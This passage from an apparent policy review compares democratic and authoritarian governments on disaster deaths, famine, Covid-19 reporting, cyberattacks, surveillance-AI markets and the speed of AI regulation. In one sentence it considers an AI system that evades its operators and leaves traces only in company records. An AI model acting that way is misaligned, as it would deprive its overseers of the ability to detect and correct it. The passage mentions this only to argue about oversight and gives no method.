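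In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) argue that voters and newspapers in a democracy demand protection, such as shelters and warning systems, but that it takes a competent administration to supply it. Using V-Dem's democracy scores and an international disaster database, they found that more democracy was associated with fewer people affected by disasters only where institutions worked well. Where institutions were poor, more people were affected in democracies than in authoritarian states. Voting for storm shelters does little good if corrupt officials pocket the money. Part of this reversal may reflect differences in reporting, because a free press can reveal victims whom an authoritarian government would leave out of its count.

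The most detailed recent study is *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025). It covers 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018, counting a flood that crossed a border once for each country. The researchers tested how much six political measures, two each for democracy, institutional quality and armed conflict, each improved predictions of the death toll. They accounted for the flood's severity and duration, the number of people exposed and local living standards. They built their models on floods up to 2014 and tested them on 311 later ones.

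Armed conflict was the best political predictor of deaths. Accountable government and effective administration also helped, but which helped more depended on the details of the model. When Vesco and colleagues gave every country New Zealand's scores on all six measures, the average predicted toll fell from about 93 deaths per flood to 48. Democracy can't be credited with the whole fall, because the exercise also gave every country New Zealand's scores for peace and the quality of its civil service, and changing one of the measures alone cut the toll by only 4%.

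Politics made a modest difference to how many people died in typical floods and a larger difference in the deadliest ones. This is encouraging for people who worry mainly about AI catastrophes, but there is little data on extreme floods. Reported death counts are also less reliable in closed societies, which could hide some of the benefit of openness.

*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), a summary by Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, illustrates its findings with two cyclones. When Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar in 2008, the military government obstructed foreign aid and neglected ethnic minorities in the flooded delta. When Cyclone Amphan hit Bangladesh in 2020, the authorities evacuated millions of people in time, and far fewer people died than in comparable storms in earlier decades. The summary credits Bangladesh's capable and accountable institutions. But V-Dem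 classed Bangladesh as an electoral autocracy in 2020, so the case is better evidence that state capacity saves lives than that democracy does.

Highly repressive states may also do better than the simple theory predicts. *Government repression and the death toll from natural disasters* found that deaths were highest at middle levels of repression and lower at both extremes. It suggests that governments that violate human rights may expect little foreign help and therefore prepare more. The same pattern would appear if the most repressive governments concealed the most deaths.

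### Famine

The best-known claim in this field is the economist Amartya Sen's, that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. In a passage quoted by Ahlbom and Povitkina, Sen calls political freedoms such as elections and free newspapers "the real force behind the elimination of famines". A famine develops over months and food usually exists somewhere, so a government can relieve the hunger if it knows about it. A democratic government learns about the hunger from newspapers and has a motive to act because it faces elections.

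Critics point to Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Defenders can answer that too few people died for it to count as a substantial famine, or that the democracy was not a functioning one. Both replies are reasonable in particular cases, but they make the claim harder to refute. Even with these exceptions, there is a strong tendency for democracies to avoid famine. None of the exceptions was close in scale to the famine in China after 1958, when local officials reported false harvests and tens of millions of people died.

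Sen also recognised that India had avoided major famines since independence but had done much less about everyday undernourishment. Deaths from chronic hunger draw less attention than deaths from famine, and no single week of them causes a scandal. Elections therefore seem to protect people best from harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone.

Disasters follow a similar pattern. Ahlbom and Povitkina describe how Turkish media attacked the government's incompetence after a series of disasters in the 1990s, which led to a better response to the 2003 Bingöl earthquake. Press conferences after Hurricane Katrina exposed the lack of local preparation in New Orleans. In both countries the scrutiny came only after people had died, which is too late if the first failure is also the worst.

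### Covid-19 and the problem of counting

Covid-19 seemed to offer a direct test of whether authoritarian states respond faster, because almost every government faced the same virus within a few months. Merkel reports that Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki (2020) found higher reported mortality in democracies at the start of the pandemic, partly because democracies reported more openly. Merkel also reports that Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) found no consistent advantage for either kind of regime in containing the first wave. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) lists Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski's paper among those showing that democracies suffered more deaths. Both descriptions of that paper may be accurate, because a country can report more deaths without having contained the virus any worse.

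Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries, but the first records 90% of these deaths and the second 50%. The official figures would be 900 and 500 per million, so the more honest country would appear to have an 80% higher death rate.

Annaka looked for this effect in 108 countries, using reported deaths up to 12 December 2020. Democracies reported more deaths, with a correlation of 0.38 or 0.48 depending on the measure of democracy. But deaths correlated more strongly, at 0.65, with an index of how willingly governments disclose economic data. Once Annaka allowed for disclosure, wealth, age, testing and other factors, democracy no longer had a statistically significant relationship with deaths, but disclosure still did. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index, a rise of 2.83 points, was associated with about 36% more reported deaths (the estimated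 coefficient was 0.109, and exp(2.83 × 0.109) − 1 ≈ 0.36).

This makes concealment a plausible explanation of the authoritarian lead, but not the only one. Democracies have older populations, and Annaka found that controlling for the share of people over 65 also weakened the link between democracy and deaths. The statistical model also holds the number of confirmed cases constant, so in effect it compares deaths between countries with the same number of known infections. If an authoritarian government had prevented infections by locking down early, the model would leave out most of that success.

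Other researchers avoided relying on official counts by using excess deaths, the number of people who died from any cause minus the number who would normally have died. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared excess deaths with official Covid deaths and found that the advantage of autocracies probably existed only in the official figures. Autocracies also had a larger gap between the two numbers, even after allowing for the severity of the epidemic, the quality of government and other factors that affect the gap, which is the best evidence that authoritarian governments under-reported more.

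A health ministry can under-report COVID-19 deaths without inventing numbers, by counting only people who tested positive, only those who died in hospital, or only those who died within a few weeks of a test. Neumayer and Plümper mention that Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before mid-August 2021. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths. Democracies sometimes interfered as well. *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data for evidence-informed health policy* reports that officials in Florida told medical examiners to remove causes of death from their lists. Neumayer and Plümper think that all governments want to look successful, but that democracies have less opportunity to cheat because their health agencies are more independent and journalists may catch them.

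Concealment also damages the government's own response. If people believe the virus is no worse than flu, they take fewer precautions, and more of them die. A government that hid AI incidents would create the same false sense of safety among companies and hospitals that use AI systems.

Using excess deaths can even reverse the early result. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found that countries with higher democracy scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020, with a correlation of −0.45 across 80 countries. Only ten of the 80 were authoritarian and eleven were hybrids, because few authoritarian states record deaths well enough to be included. Excess deaths can also have causes other than the epidemic. Armenia, which had the highest figure, fought a war that autumn.

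The five parts of the democracy index in that study correlated differently with excess deaths. The correlation was −0.34 for elections and pluralism, −0.46 for the functioning of government and −0.54 for political culture. Elections most clearly separate a democracy from an autocracy, yet they were less strongly associated with lower excess deaths than the functioning of government was. The excess-death studies cast serious doubt on the early authoritarian lead, but they give only weak support to the idea that democracy itself saved lives.

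Merkel describes Annaka's paper as a study of excess mortality, but Annaka used reported deaths. Merkel's "moderate" rating for crisis management therefore rests on slightly less evidence from excess deaths than it appears to.

Merkel cites a study of mobility data by Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), which showed that Europeans followed Covid-19 restrictions more closely where they trusted their politicians more. Goldstein and Wiedemann (2021) found a similar link between compliance and people's trust in one another. These results support the second step of the theoretical argument, that trust leads to cooperation. They don't establish the first step, that democracy leads to trust, because most of Europe is democratic and trust still varies widely within it. An authoritarian government that people trust could benefit in the same way.

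### China's exit from zero-Covid

Averages across countries can hide cases like China's. Local officials in Wuhan suppressed early warnings, but the central government locked down the city in January 2020 and then kept the virus largely out of the country for two years. Mass testing, quarantine and closed borders, which few governments could have imposed so widely, probably saved very many lives before vaccines existed.

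By 2022 China's zero-COVID policy was failing. The Omicron variant spread so easily that cities had to lock down repeatedly, and Shanghai's residents spent about two months at home that spring. Other countries had used vaccines to move away from strict controls, but many of China's oldest people had not received enough doses. Vaccinating them would have been the best use of the time gained by the lockdowns. Officials had little reason to say so while the policy was closely identified with the country's leader, Xi Jinping.

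In late November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, and many Chinese blamed Covid barriers for delaying the rescue. Protests followed in several cities. On 7 December, at the start of winter, the government dropped most of its controls, giving hospitals little time to prepare. It later reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, a figure that excluded deaths at home. Most outside estimates of the wave's death toll are between one and two million.

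In this case, the government acted fast but corrected its policy late. A government that waits until a policy collapses keeps it for too long and then has to change course too quickly. New Zealand and Australia, both democracies, also closed their borders early, but they reopened in stages after vaccinating most adults. Their governments had to defend the timetable to an opposition and a press that wanted to know the plan.

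Even so, the final comparison partly favors China. Two million deaths would be about 1,400 per million people, while the United States reported more than 3,000 per million over the whole pandemic. China's speed may have saved more lives than were lost to its slow correction. But the late exit shows that China could have saved many more with the same early measures and a better way of finding out that they had stopped working.

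### Who starts cyberattacks

Research on cyber conflict has to consider separately how states attack and how well they defend themselves. Democracies appear more restrained in attack. Merkel reports that Hunter, Albert and Garrett (2021) found that states with stronger political rights were less likely to start publicly observable cyberattacks, even after controlling for cyber capability and geopolitical circumstances. A follow-up study that tracked countries over time reached the same conclusion. Other work found that democracies rarely attack each other and mainly target authoritarian or mixed regimes.

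Merkel's explanation is that lawyers, legislators and officials must often review an operation before it goes ahead, and that a democratic government risks a backlash if the operation harms civilians or escalates. Lawyers' objections to an American operation after the Sony hack fit this explanation.

Counting only "publicly observable" attacks is a serious limitation, because victims in open societies reveal more attacks than victims elsewhere, as Goldsmith and Russell observed. A successful American intrusion into a Chinese ministry may never enter the data. Openness made democracies look worse than they were during Covid-19, but it probably makes them look better in cyber conflict, since a disproportionate share of uncounted attacks are on authoritarian states.

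A country that holds back from attacking also protects other countries more than itself. If the finding is right, New Zealand takes less risk by relying on American models than on Chinese ones, but its hospitals are not necessarily any harder to break into.

### What predicts good cyber defence

Regime type is a poor guide to how well a country defends itself against cyberattacks. Merkel concludes from Creese and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2023) that national cybersecurity depends more on effective government, coordination between agencies, consistent regulation and steady investment in expertise than on democratic participation. Kleiner (2025) found that consolidated democracies and stable authoritarian states often do better than hybrid or weakly organised regimes. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2026) found that membership of international organisations helps explain why countries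 adopt national cybersecurity strategies, because governments copy ideas and get help from one another.

This finding deserves some weight because it goes against the interests of the organisation that commissioned the review. It is also consistent with the disaster studies, in which democracy helped mainly where the administration worked. To secure its hospitals, a country needs people who can write sensible rules, inspect networks and respond when something goes wrong.

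Democracy may improve the quality of government over decades by exposing corruption and removing incompetent leaders. A study that holds the quality of government constant would leave out this indirect benefit and understate democracy's usefulness. Vesco and colleagues raise the same problem with economic growth, which democracy may also encourage. Their political measures mattered somewhat more when they did not control for living standards.

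The other qualification is that measures of preparation don't show how well a country will withstand an attack. A country with a strategy, an agency and a trained workforce can still suffer a severe one. Outcomes are harder to compare because governments and companies conceal intrusions, and there is no measure of harm from cyberattacks equivalent to excess deaths in epidemics. A stable authoritarian state could have excellent institutions on paper and still not learn about a breach that a frightened local official had hidden.

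The cyber studies also provide little evidence about which parts of society contribute. They measure national preparedness, and a high score could come from an excellent government agency or from hundreds of companies and volunteers who share warnings. The studies weaken the claim that democracies are more secure simply because they are democracies, but they don't show that a whole-of-society approach is useless. Such an approach may depend on a capable government, since companies and volunteers need somebody competent to report to.

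### How closely these hazards resemble AI risk

How far these results apply to AI depends on how fast the hazard develops, how visible it is, who controls the relevant technology and whether anyone can undo the damage.

| Hazard | Speed | Visibility | Control of the technology | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Hours or days, often with a forecast | Obvious | Mostly governments, which run dams and warning systems | The water recedes, but the dead are lost |
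| Famine | Months | High if reporters can work freely | Farmers, traders and governments | Relief can stop it partway |
| Epidemic | Weeks, with rapid growth | Low at first, then high | Public and private hospitals, laboratories and vaccine makers | Very hard to reverse once the disease is widespread |
| Cyberattack | Seconds to months | Often low, even for the victim | Mostly companies | Firms can usually restore systems, but not the secrecy of stolen data |

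Of the three, cyberattacks are the closest comparison, because an AI-enabled attack is itself a cyberattack. The lesson about capacity should carry over, but existing studies rely mainly on years when human experts found and exploited most flaws. If AI cuts the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from weeks to hours, a well-organised ministry may matter less than each company's ability to install a fix the same day.

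Model theft is also a kind of cyberattack, but a developer can't undo it by restoring a backup, because the spy still has a copy of the weights and may run it for years. National averages are a particularly weak guide to this risk, since it depends on the defences of a handful of companies. A country could score well on cybersecurity overall while one careless developer lost its best model.

Misuse is more varied. AI-enabled fraud is frequent, usually visible and often reversible, so governments can learn from experience, and the arguments for speed and correction both apply. If someone used a model to help create a dangerous pathogen, the result would be an epidemic, and the Covid-19 evidence would apply directly. Early action and honest reporting of figures would both be very valuable.

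Floods and famines provide some of the best evidence for democracy, but they are a poor guide to loss of control over AI. Elections protect people from these hazards because the deaths are visible and everyone knows whom to blame. An AI system that evades its operators may leave traces only in a company's internal records. The first weeks of an epidemic are a closer match, because only a few people see the early signs, they may have reasons to keep quiet, and the harm from delay can grow quickly.

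In the Covid-19 studies, the main danger was a government that controlled both the health authorities and the press. With frontier AI, however, the first evidence usually belongs to a private company, in the United States as well as in China. Researchers caught governments hiding Covid deaths by comparing the official count with total deaths from all causes. Nobody has a comparable independent count of incidents inside AI companies.

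## Statistical studies of state demand, data and trade in AI

Economists have directly tested whether authoritarian rule helps AI development, so their results do not depend on comparing AI with floods or epidemics. Their studies measure capability and political control, using how much software companies release, how much surveillance technology police forces buy, and how often people protest. They do not measure safety, but they are relevant here because they test part of the case for centralised capacity.

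The best-known of these studies, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers facial recognition in China. It proposes a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI reduces later unrest, and the contracts help companies develop more products. It tests each link separately.

### From unrest to police purchases

The data on unrest came from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, including calls for a change of leadership and threats of boycotts. Beraja and colleagues searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system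 that covered at least 30 million people.

They compared each prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) with itself over time, and allowed for nationwide changes from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means that about 18 more events, a very large increase given the average of 2.4 per prefecture each quarter, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, so the police were probably reacting to events rather than preparing for them.

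Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. For example, a city that grew quickly might have had more disputes over land and also more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects unrest but is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives police no reason to buy software three months later. The researchers started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Two of the three strongest predictors combined local weather with the occurrence of unrest elsewhere in China that day, because weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest.

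With this method the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. It hardly changed with controls for local income and government revenue, which bad weather might also affect. This supports the view that unrest causes purchases. The size of the effect is less certain, because the procedure splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24. Weather on its own did not strongly predict unrest either, so the method relies on national waves of protest as well as on chance variation in the weather.

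Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. They seem to have been using the technology, not just buying it to impress their superiors.

The main analysis left out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, so it shows how local authorities respond to trouble and offers little evidence that one central authority can direct an industry well.

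### From police AI to less unrest

Prefectures with more unrest buy more AI, so a direct comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. They found that one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, so a local government's general enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the result.

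This result is less secure than the one about purchases. The weather varies by chance, but how much AI a police force owns does not, and well-equipped prefectures may have differed in other ways. The basic estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reached the 5% level in some versions with more controls. Undercounting could also distort the result, as with Covid-19 deaths. If well-equipped police forces were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show less unrest even where just as much occurred. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship probably does not explain the whole effect.

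They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Even if the technology works as they think, fewer protests both help and hurt a government that has trouble learning about its own failures, because protests reveal them. For example, if the police had been able to prevent the protests of November 2022, zero-Covid might have lasted longer.

### What police contracts did for companies

To test the last link, Beraja and colleagues compared each company before and after its first police contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies released about ten more software products, an increase of roughly 49%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

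A company that wins a contract in a tense city may also gain political connections, so the researchers also compared these companies with others whose first contract in similar conditions came from a different kind of agency, such as a hospital. The table gives the estimated number of extra products after two years.

| Comparison | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Companies without a contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
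| Companies with a contract from a non-police agency | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The figures in the last row are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues argue that this comparison is too strict, because money is one way a contract helps a company. They also found similar, statistically significant figures when they used the weather to predict unrest. Still, the drop suggests that much of the benefit may come from the size of the contracts, and a large contract from a democratic government could have the same effect.

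The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as small inventions rather than breakthroughs. Exports are a better sign of quality, and companies with police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, though from a very low base. Chinese companies also held the top four places in a ranking of facial-recognition accuracy by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. But product counts don't distinguish secure products from ones that leak data, and a system that holds the faces of 30 million people is a valuable target.

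Other facial-recognition companies did not appear to lose out. The researchers could not tell whether the growth of facial recognition took talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

The study compares places and companies inside one authoritarian state, so it can't show whether China did better than it would have done as a democracy. Beraja and colleagues point to DARPA, the American military research agency, whose work contributed to the internet. Beraja says in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the findings do not contradict the evidence that democratic institutions help economies grow. The study makes a good case that repression did not stop innovation in this industry and probably encouraged it.

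### Government data as an input

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) suggests that working for the police can help a company sell software to shops because the work gives it access to data. A company that trains an algorithm on police video can reuse the data, or the trained algorithm, in a commercial product.

The study compared police contracts from prefectures with many surveillance cameras and prefectures with few. Over three years, companies with contracts from the high-camera prefectures released about two more commercial products than companies with contracts from the low-camera ones. Companies in both groups worked for the police, so prestige and official connections are less likely to explain the difference. However, the number of cameras is only a rough guide to how much data each company received.

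Their model treats a company's commercial output as a function of four inputs:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, staff and equipment)

More government data helps a company directly because the company can use it for both government and commercial customers. It can also help indirectly if the company builds better tools for handling large datasets. But the total effect could be zero if private data would have been a good enough substitute, or negative if the government contract takes too many engineers away from commercial work. Facial recognition is a favourable case because no private company has anything like the police's supply of street video.

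In an earlier draft, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) modelled the whole economy and found that government data could raise growth but improved welfare only when the data was useful enough for both government and commercial products. Otherwise, people lost more from reduced consumption, as resources went into innovation, than they gained from growth. They also concluded that privacy rules could reduce innovation and still benefit citizens.

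### Data against creativity

Authoritarian rule also harms research. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, weigh this harm against the benefit of more data. In their model, a cause-and-effect diagram without equations, a regime stays in power through repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending.

Censorship makes information expensive. In 2013, for instance, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the whole web. Surveillance makes researchers less creative. Karpa and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people lost interest in a task if they believed an observer wanted to control them, but became more motivated if they believed the observer wanted to help. But surveillance also produces data that the state can give to companies, and the AI built with that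 data makes surveillance and censorship cheaper.

Which effect is larger depends on what AI research needs most. Karpa and colleagues expected the United States to stay ahead if progress required new ideas, but thought China might overtake it if progress came from training existing methods on more data. In their figures for 2015–2019, China had 13 of the 20 institutions with the most AI publications, but only one of the 20 with the most AI publications in leading journals. This fits their idea that surveillance makes researchers productive but less original, although a young, fast-growing research system might show the same pattern.

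The optimistic half of the argument assumes that data is the scarcest input. Karpa and colleagues take this from Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, who wrote in 2018 that the quantity of data becomes decisive once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent. The argument also assumes that the state shares the data it collects. The security services have good reasons to share it, but Karpa and colleagues report that local governments have little to gain from providing data for self-driving cars or speech recognition, and worry that sharing it will get them into trouble. In those fields, Chinese researchers often had worse data than researchers in America or Europe.

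Klarl, Karpa and colleagues (2023), in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth*, turned the idea into a mathematical growth model. The government pays for surveillance by taxing profits and by selling data to research companies:

surveillance = tax rate × output + income from data sales

In the model by Klarl and colleagues, a fraction of surveillance becomes usable data, which companies combine with private data and researchers' work to develop new algorithms. They assume that surveillance makes researchers less creative, and that citizens value the security it brings but dislike the loss of privacy. In the model, the loss of creativity and the gain from data cancel out in the long run, so surveillance changes the growth rate of algorithms only temporarily. Klarl and colleagues concluded that authoritarian institutions still reduce innovation on average, and that autocracies can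 do better only in data-heavy fields and under specific conditions.

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the value of the data. Suppose that:

new algorithms = creativity × data^b

Here b measures how strongly output depends on data. If surveillance cuts creativity by 10% and doubles the available data, output is multiplied by 0.9 × 2^b. It rises by about 11% if b is 0.3, falls by about 4% if b is 0.1, and stays the same if b is about 0.15. But if the state's data adds only 1% to what companies already have, output falls by nearly 10% even when b is 0.3. A surveillance state therefore gains only where its data is both useful and hard to get elsewhere.

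### Who buys surveillance AI

If authoritarian states make better surveillance technology, they may also help other governments control their citizens. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mainly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

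Some pairs of countries trade heavily in general, so the researchers compared surveillance AI deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI than this trade would suggest, and more likely to buy it from China. They were especially likely to do so in years of unrest. American exports showed no such political bias.

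Ünver and Ertan, in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used three datasets from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank to test whether regime type predicts where a country buys AI. The United States and China both sold to democracies and authoritarian states, and China sold to more countries. Regime type helped explain American exports but not Chinese ones.

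Simple averages from the export study by Beraja and colleagues suggest how both could be right. The table gives the number of deals per importing country.

| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

American companies averaged three times as many deals with each strong democracy as with each of the other countries, while China's preference for the other countries was much weaker. These averages fit Ünver and Ertan's result. Beraja and colleagues, however, asked whether a supplier's surveillance AI goes to different countries than its other technology. If American companies sell most of their advanced products mainly to democracies, their AI exports show no special bias by this comparison. The two papers also define AI exports differently, so method may not fully explain their disagreement.

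Both papers depend on what companies and journalists make public. An American company may prefer not to advertise a sale to a dictator, which would make the share of American exports going to democracies look larger than it is. Beraja and colleagues left the United States out of the comparison as a check and got very similar results for China. In their data, a contract to secure one bridge counts the same as a contract to monitor a whole city.

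The technology's effect on the countries that buy it is even harder to determine. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also tended to weaken their democratic institutions. In an article for interest.co.nz, they attribute both the purchases and the decline to governments' pursuit of control, and do not claim that the AI caused the decline. Ünver and Ertan (2023) looked at importers from 2010 to 2020 and found that buyers of American AI had also become more authoritarian. Chinese exports went mainly to poorer countries and American exports to richer ones, so some apparent effects of the supplier may be effects of poverty.

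For most of their measures, Ünver and Ertan also found no significant effect of imported AI on state capacity. A government that buys a surveillance system does not necessarily get better at carrying out its decisions, and so may be no better at protecting its hospitals from hackers.

### From facial recognition to general-purpose models

The Chinese contracts date from before 2020. Developers now train general-purpose models mostly on public text and code, which companies in any country can collect. In the model by Beraja and colleagues, this makes private data a close substitute for government data, and the advantage of a police contract could disappear. For example, video of pedestrians would do little to help a language model find a flaw in a hospital's software.

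Other government data, such as medical records and court judgments, could still improve specialised systems, and a state with weak privacy laws can share them more easily. But Karpa and colleagues report that poor institutions had held back China's use of the millions of health records it had already collected. A democracy can also give researchers access to health data under legal safeguards, so the advantage of weak privacy laws is one of degree.

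Chips are a bigger problem for the theory, because Lee's argument about data applies only once a country has enough computing power. Developers of frontier models have rarely had as much as they wanted, and American export controls have made the shortage worse for Chinese companies. Surveillance can't produce chips, though a central government can pay for chip factories and decide which companies get scarce supplies. The studies of facial recognition don't test whether a central government does this well.

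The benefit of government demand is more likely to carry over to other kinds of AI than the benefit of government data, because a large contract gives a developer income and a reason to improve its product, whatever kind of model it makes. This favours governments that spend heavily on AI, which both democracies and authoritarian states can do.

Censorship, however, should matter more for language models than it did for facial recognition. But Yang and Roberts, and Waight and colleagues, measured the political biases that censorship introduces, and neither study shows that it makes a model worse at mathematics or programming.

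The small gap between the best Chinese and American models suggests that any general loss of ability from censorship is modest. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese developers who distil American models can acquire abilities that their own training data might not have produced. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical small models, one on censored text and one on the uncensored version, and compare how well they find software flaws and how they answer political questions.

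## How fast governments have made AI rules

Gardels argues that a state with few veto players can bring AI under control sooner. Part of this claim can be checked against the dates in official documents. Chinese regulators have moved much faster than the EU. But China's legislature took about as long to amend its Cybersecurity Law as the EU took to pass the AI Act, and Japan's parliament passed an AI law as quickly as any Chinese regulator issued a rule.

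### From first draft to application

Times in the table run from the first published draft or bill. Adoption is the day officials issued or signed the final text, except in Japan, where it is the day of the final vote. The application dates for the AI Act come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A dash marks a stage without a definite date.

| Rule | First draft | Adoption | Application | Days from draft to adoption | Days from adoption to application |
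|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms, including the registry | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 126 | 60 |
| China: deepfakes and other synthetic media | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 301 | 46 |
| China: generative AI services | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 90 | 36 |
| China: labels on AI-generated content | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 174 | 178 |
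| China: AI companions | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 104 | 96 |
| China: guidelines on AI agents | – | May 2026 | – | – | – |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | – | 7 Sep 2026 | – | – | – |
| China: Cybersecurity Law amendment | 14 Sep 2022 | 28 Oct 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1,140 | 65 |
| EU: AI Act, first prohibitions | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 1,149 | 234 |
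| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,149 | 415 |
| EU: AI Act, most high-risk systems | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 | 1,149 | 1,267 |
| EU: AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act | 19 Nov 2025 | 8 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | 231 | 19 |
| US: Take It Down Act, duties of platforms | 18 Jun 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 335 | 365 |
| California: frontier AI law (SB 53) | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 265 | 94 |
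| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 28 Feb 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 89 | 96 |

The first five Chinese rules each went from draft to application in less than a year, while the EU's rules on general-purpose models took more than four years.

Rules requiring labels on deepfakes allow a fairly direct comparison between the EU and China. The EU proposed its rule in April 2021, nine months before China published a draft. But China's rule applied from January 2023, and the EU's from August 2026, about three and a half years later.

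Another way to measure speed is to count from when the technology appeared. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's rules on generative AI began to apply 258 days later (about 8 months), and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after 976 days (about 32 months). The earlier illustrative model of speed and correction assumed delays of 4 months for a fast state and 24 for a slow one. If the real delays replace those numbers and everything else stays the same, the fast state still suffers only about half as much harm as the slow one.

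However, these comparisons mix different kinds of law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the five quick rules, mostly together with other ministries and always without a vote in the legislature. The AI Act is a statute that needed agreement from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Its closest Chinese counterpart in the table is the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took nine days less. Even this comparison is imperfect, because early drafts of the amendment dealt mainly with penalties and drafters added the AI clause late.

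Elected governments can also act fast when they bypass the legislature. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The order did not need approval from Congress, so President Trump could also revoke it without a vote, which he did 448 days later.

Parliaments can be quick too. Japan's passed its AI law in 89 days, one day fewer than China's rules on generative AI took. Legislators had little to dispute, since the law promotes AI, creates a strategy office under the prime minister and imposes no fines on companies. South Korea's parliament passed a more demanding law in December 2024, after merging 19 bills. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

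California's experience supports Gardels's point that each veto player can delay or dilute a rule. In September 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that relies mainly on disclosure. That was 600 days after SB 1047 was introduced.

The first published draft is also a rough starting point. Chinese ministries do much of their drafting in private, while the European Commission consulted publicly on AI for over a year before April 2021. The table leaves out both periods, and only the European one can be measured.

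### China's missing general law

The part of China's programme that most resembles the AI Act has stalled. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, but neither plan produced one. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reports that the legislature's plan for 2026 leaves the project at the research and drafting stage, with a review if circumstances allow.

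In a Legal Daily interview, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng defends China's practice of passing small, quick rules for urgent problems, learning from them, and writing a general statute once it understands the technology and its uses. He thinks a comprehensive law that tried to cover every industry could become a set of empty principles. His argument is similar to Amodei's that detailed American rules in 2023 would have missed the real risks.

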